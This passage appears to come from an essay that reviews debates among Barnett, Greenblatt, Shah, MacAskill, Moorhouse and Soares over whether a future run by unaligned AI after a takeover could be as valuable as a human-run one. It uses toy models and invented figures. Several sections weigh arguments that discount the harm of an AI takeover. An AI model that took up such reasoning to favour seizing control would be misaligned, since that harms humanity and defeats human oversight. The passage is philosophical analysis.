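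Barnett concluded that alignment is "plausibly approximately neutral" for a total utilitarian, and in the comments he put the chance that it does harm by utilitarian standards above 30%. He still supported alignment because it would benefit people alive today. He was much less keen on delaying AI, which he thought would probably harm those people more than it helped them if the risk of extinction was below about one in three. Bostrom's 2026 timing paper models the same tradeoff. Valuing the human species for its own sake would be a reason to support both alignment and delay, but Barnett rejected that view as speciesist.

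Barnett aimed the post partly at people who apply Bostrom's 2003 argument to AI without noticing that AIs might replace us after a takeover instead of leaving the universe empty. He is right that the argument doesn't cover that case. But he mainly shows that the evidence is weak on both sides, which doesn't make a human future and an AI future equally good. A total utilitarian still has to act on her best guess, and several of his readers thought that guess should favour humans.

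### Would humans aim at the good more often?

One reader thought total utilitarians should support alignment because it keeps open the option of building AIs with inhuman values later, if we learn that they would use the universe well. Barnett answered that this privileges the values of one species, and that future generations will replace everyone now alive anyway, with values that may also differ from ours. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explained that the two disagree because the option is valuable only if you expect the people who hold it to choose well.

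Greenblatt did expect some of them to choose well, and thought that nearly all value would come from those who deliberately try to create it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation has 1 unit of computing power. It spends 99% of this on its economy and its own comfort, which yields 1 unit of welfare per unit of power, and 1% on minds designed to have wonderful lives, which yields 1,000. The designed minds then account for 10 units of welfare and everything else for 0.99. If that is roughly right, the selfishness of most humans and most AIs hardly matters, and the relevant comparison is between the few humans and the few AIs who want to do good.

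He expected humans who think carefully for a very long time to agree more with each other, and with him, than AIs would, because training might leave AIs with messy and peculiar values. In a comment thread, he made a rough guess that, by his own standards, a future run by other humans would fall short of the possible value by a factor of 5 to 20, and one run by unaligned AI by a factor of 20 to 100. On these figures, a future under human control could be anywhere from equally good to twenty times as good as one under unaligned AI.

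Barnett objected that selfish happiness counts too. An AI that gives itself intense bliss raises total welfare as much as if it had given that bliss to someone else. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to multiply, so there would be too few of them to matter much. Barnett thought this might count against alignment, because a small, rich human population could contain far less welfare than a huge population of poorer AIs.

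Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, used a toy model to argue in favor of humans. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values, one of which is utilitarianism. Humanity holds 1,000 of them and gives each equal weight. Utilitarianism is one of the 1,000, because some people are utilitarians, so it gets 1/1,000 of the weight in a future that reflects human values. If an unaligned AI also holds 1,000 of the million, drawn at random, the chance that utilitarianism is among them is only 1 in 1,000. Its expected weight is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

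The conclusion depends heavily on how likely minds unlike ours are to arrive at utilitarianism. Barnett thought that creating lots of good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious minds might arrive at. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the AI's values included it, its expected weight would be 1/10,000, and the human advantage would shrink from a thousandfold to tenfold. Shah doubted that simplicity explains why some humans are utilitarians. He thought pleasure, pain and empathy explain much of it, and AIs might lack them. In the usual training method, for instance, the system doesn't receive its reward as an input, so it's unclear whether it could experience the reward as pleasure.

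Late in the exchange, Barnett and Shah turned out to have been imagining different kinds of AI. By "unaligned" Barnett meant what companies would build if alignment researchers quit tomorrow. Engineers would still train it to be helpful, and it would resemble an employee who does the job without sharing the employer's goals. Shah thought he might agree with Barnett about such an AI, but would describe it as the product of fairly successful alignment. Barnett's case is therefore strongest for AIs that resemble us, and gives much less reason for optimism about alien ones.

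Greenblatt's hope that thoughtful people will agree is also open to doubt. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse discuss it at length in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought. They expect superintelligent advisers to let everyone explore where millions of years of reflection would lead them, but people may not want to act on the conclusions. For example, you might suspect that after years of moral thought you would no longer spend money on a birthday present for your partner, but still buy one now.

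MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably seem alien to most people, who might not act on it. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same view. Even two hedonists who agree on everything else would still have to agree on which experience is best and which physical structure produces it most efficiently.

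MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that wealth will make people much more altruistic. Greenblatt had pointed out that the very rich already devote a large share of their wealth to what they call altruism. They estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

### Why survival may secure little of the possible value

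If these doubts are justified, a human-run future may be a low standard for AIs to meet. MacAskill distinguishes the chance that we survive this century from the value of the future if we do. His illustrative figures, which are close to his real views, are an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best we could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

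He treats an AI takeover, like extinction, as a future with almost no value. If Barnett is right that AIs could have good lives, preventing a takeover would add even less value. For example, if the whole 20% risk came from AIs that would create half as much value as humans would, removing it would add only 1% of the best future's value.

These figures describe the size of each problem, not how easily anyone can solve it. MacAskill is unsure how much anyone can do to improve the future, so he doesn't claim that improving it should come before ensuring survival.

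His estimate of 10% is low partly because he and Moorhouse think the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that one low score can make the whole value low. In their example, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.021, and raising the third score to 1 would bring the product to about 0.71. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 0.03 and one in a thousand is worth about 0.48 or more.

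The same method can compare a human future with an AI one. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Factor | Run by humans | Run by unaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of reachable resources in use** | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Share of minds that are conscious** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **How well society treats them** | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Welfare per unit of resources, compared with the best** | 0.1 | 0.02 |
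| **Product** | 0.0225 | 0.0081 |

The AI future has the higher average score but only 36% of the human future's value, because it scores so badly on the last factor. A takeover would reduce the future's value by 0.0144, while doubling humans' score on the last factor to 0.2 would increase it by 0.0225. So a total utilitarian could think that humans would do nearly three times as well as AIs and still find more to gain from improving what humans do than from preventing a takeover.

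### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

The value of survival also depends on how value grows with resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live freely on or near a restored Earth, without war and with very little suffering. Many people would consider this close to the best possible future.

For total utilitarians, value rises in proportion to resources and has no upper limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse count 20 billion galaxies within reach, so filling only the Milky Way with perfect lives would achieve one 20-billionth of the achievable value. If the best arrangement of matter yields far more welfare than nearly all others, a near-best future also requires most of those galaxies to contain something very close to that arrangement.

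A bounded view sets a limit on how valuable things can get, so a modest utopia might come close to that limit. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, anything we add is a tiny change to an enormous total. Over such a small range, value still rises almost in proportion to resources, so this kind of bounded view is as hard to satisfy in practice as the total view.

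If the limit applies only to the difference that humanity makes, the common-sense utopia can score well, at least as long as nothing bad happens. But suppose the theory limits good and bad separately and symmetrically, and one star system's worth of good gets us more than halfway to the upper limit. Then one star system's worth of suffering gets us more than halfway to the lower limit, so a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would lose most of its value if one of its star systems contained that much suffering.

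Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this, but then a tiny improvement can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly offset by several million galaxies of joy, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible and conclude that most plausible views are hard to satisfy.

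The choice of view changes how much extinction risk a person should accept. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a cautious plan leads to the common-sense utopia with 90% probability, a near-best future with 5% and extinction with 5%. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Suppose the near-best future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the dystopia −1. On an unbounded view that values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, the cautious plan is worth about 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6. On a bounded view that values it at 0.8, the cautious plan is worth 0.77 and the ambitious one is still worth 0.6. Someone unsure which view is right again needs an exchange rate between them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find that different reasonable methods of setting it lead to different plans.

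### Trading galaxies

People with different moral views don't have to agree about the best future if they can trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He owns a small fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because nobody else wants them as much. Similarly, a minority of total utilitarians might buy every galaxy except the Milky Way and fill them with hedonium, while most people keep the Milky Way for a common-sense utopia. The result resembles Bostrom's 2014 proposal, but real people reach it by exchanging things they own, unlike the delegates in a moral parliament.

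Greenblatt described a similar market in computing power. In this example, 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to do as much good as possible, and the other 90% compete for status. The status seekers may bid up the price of land on Earth or of the prettiest stars, so the altruists can buy enormous amounts of computing power cheaply.

Trade works best when people want different things. Some may want nearby stars soon, while others don't mind where their stars are or how long they have to wait. Two sides can also share resources by creating something they both value. If one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could fill their stars with minds that are blissful and wise. Superintelligent negotiators might find many such bargains and make unbreakable contracts.

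The main obstacle is that several groups may want as many galaxies as they can get. A hedonist can't buy stars cheaply from a man who wants to cover them with statues of himself, because each extra star is worth as much to him as the last. If hedonists own 1% of all resources and every other owner wants stars just as much, the hedonists will end up with about 1%. Even people with similar values may have little to trade. Two people who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

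Threats can make trade worse than useless. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her. Hedonic Treader had feared the same kind of extortion with dolorium.

Trade also requires that people with good values own something at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if whoever first reaches a star system may keep it, a tiny number of people could end up owning nearly everything. A dictator who already controls the galaxies has no need to bargain with people who would use them better. Some of their early readers thought even a dictator would work out what is good and do it, but that requires the kind of moral agreement that MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt. An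 unaligned AI that had seized everything would have no need to bargain either, so a total utilitarian who relies on trade has a strong reason to prevent a takeover, unless she expects the AI to share her values.

### Accepting successors on terms

Few of these writers insist that the future belong to biological humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that society could reach a near-best future with AI systems in charge, if those systems arrived at the right moral view and wanted to act on it. Greenblatt told Barnett that if humans and unaligned AIs would both waste most of the universe, the sensible response was to campaign for a third option, in which humanity would willingly hand most of its resources to a carefully built successor whose moral views nearly everyone could accept as reasonable.

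Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. But they don't object to non-human minds as such. Soares wrote in 2023 that he would count it as a win if the future were full of strange artificial minds having their own kind of fun, even if he couldn't understand it. He expects the universe to be bleak under the AIs we would actually get, because they won't care about fun or joy unless someone works out how to make them care.

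Soares and Barnett could therefore agree that a civilisation of happy machines would be valuable. Barnett thinks training on human data makes such a civilisation fairly likely even if alignment fails, whereas Soares thinks people would have to bring it about deliberately, and that nobody yet knows how. Even if Barnett is right, some people would still object to being replaced. One of Barnett's readers said that he, like many others, preferred humans, and warned Barnett to be careful about appearing to plot the downfall of human civilisation.
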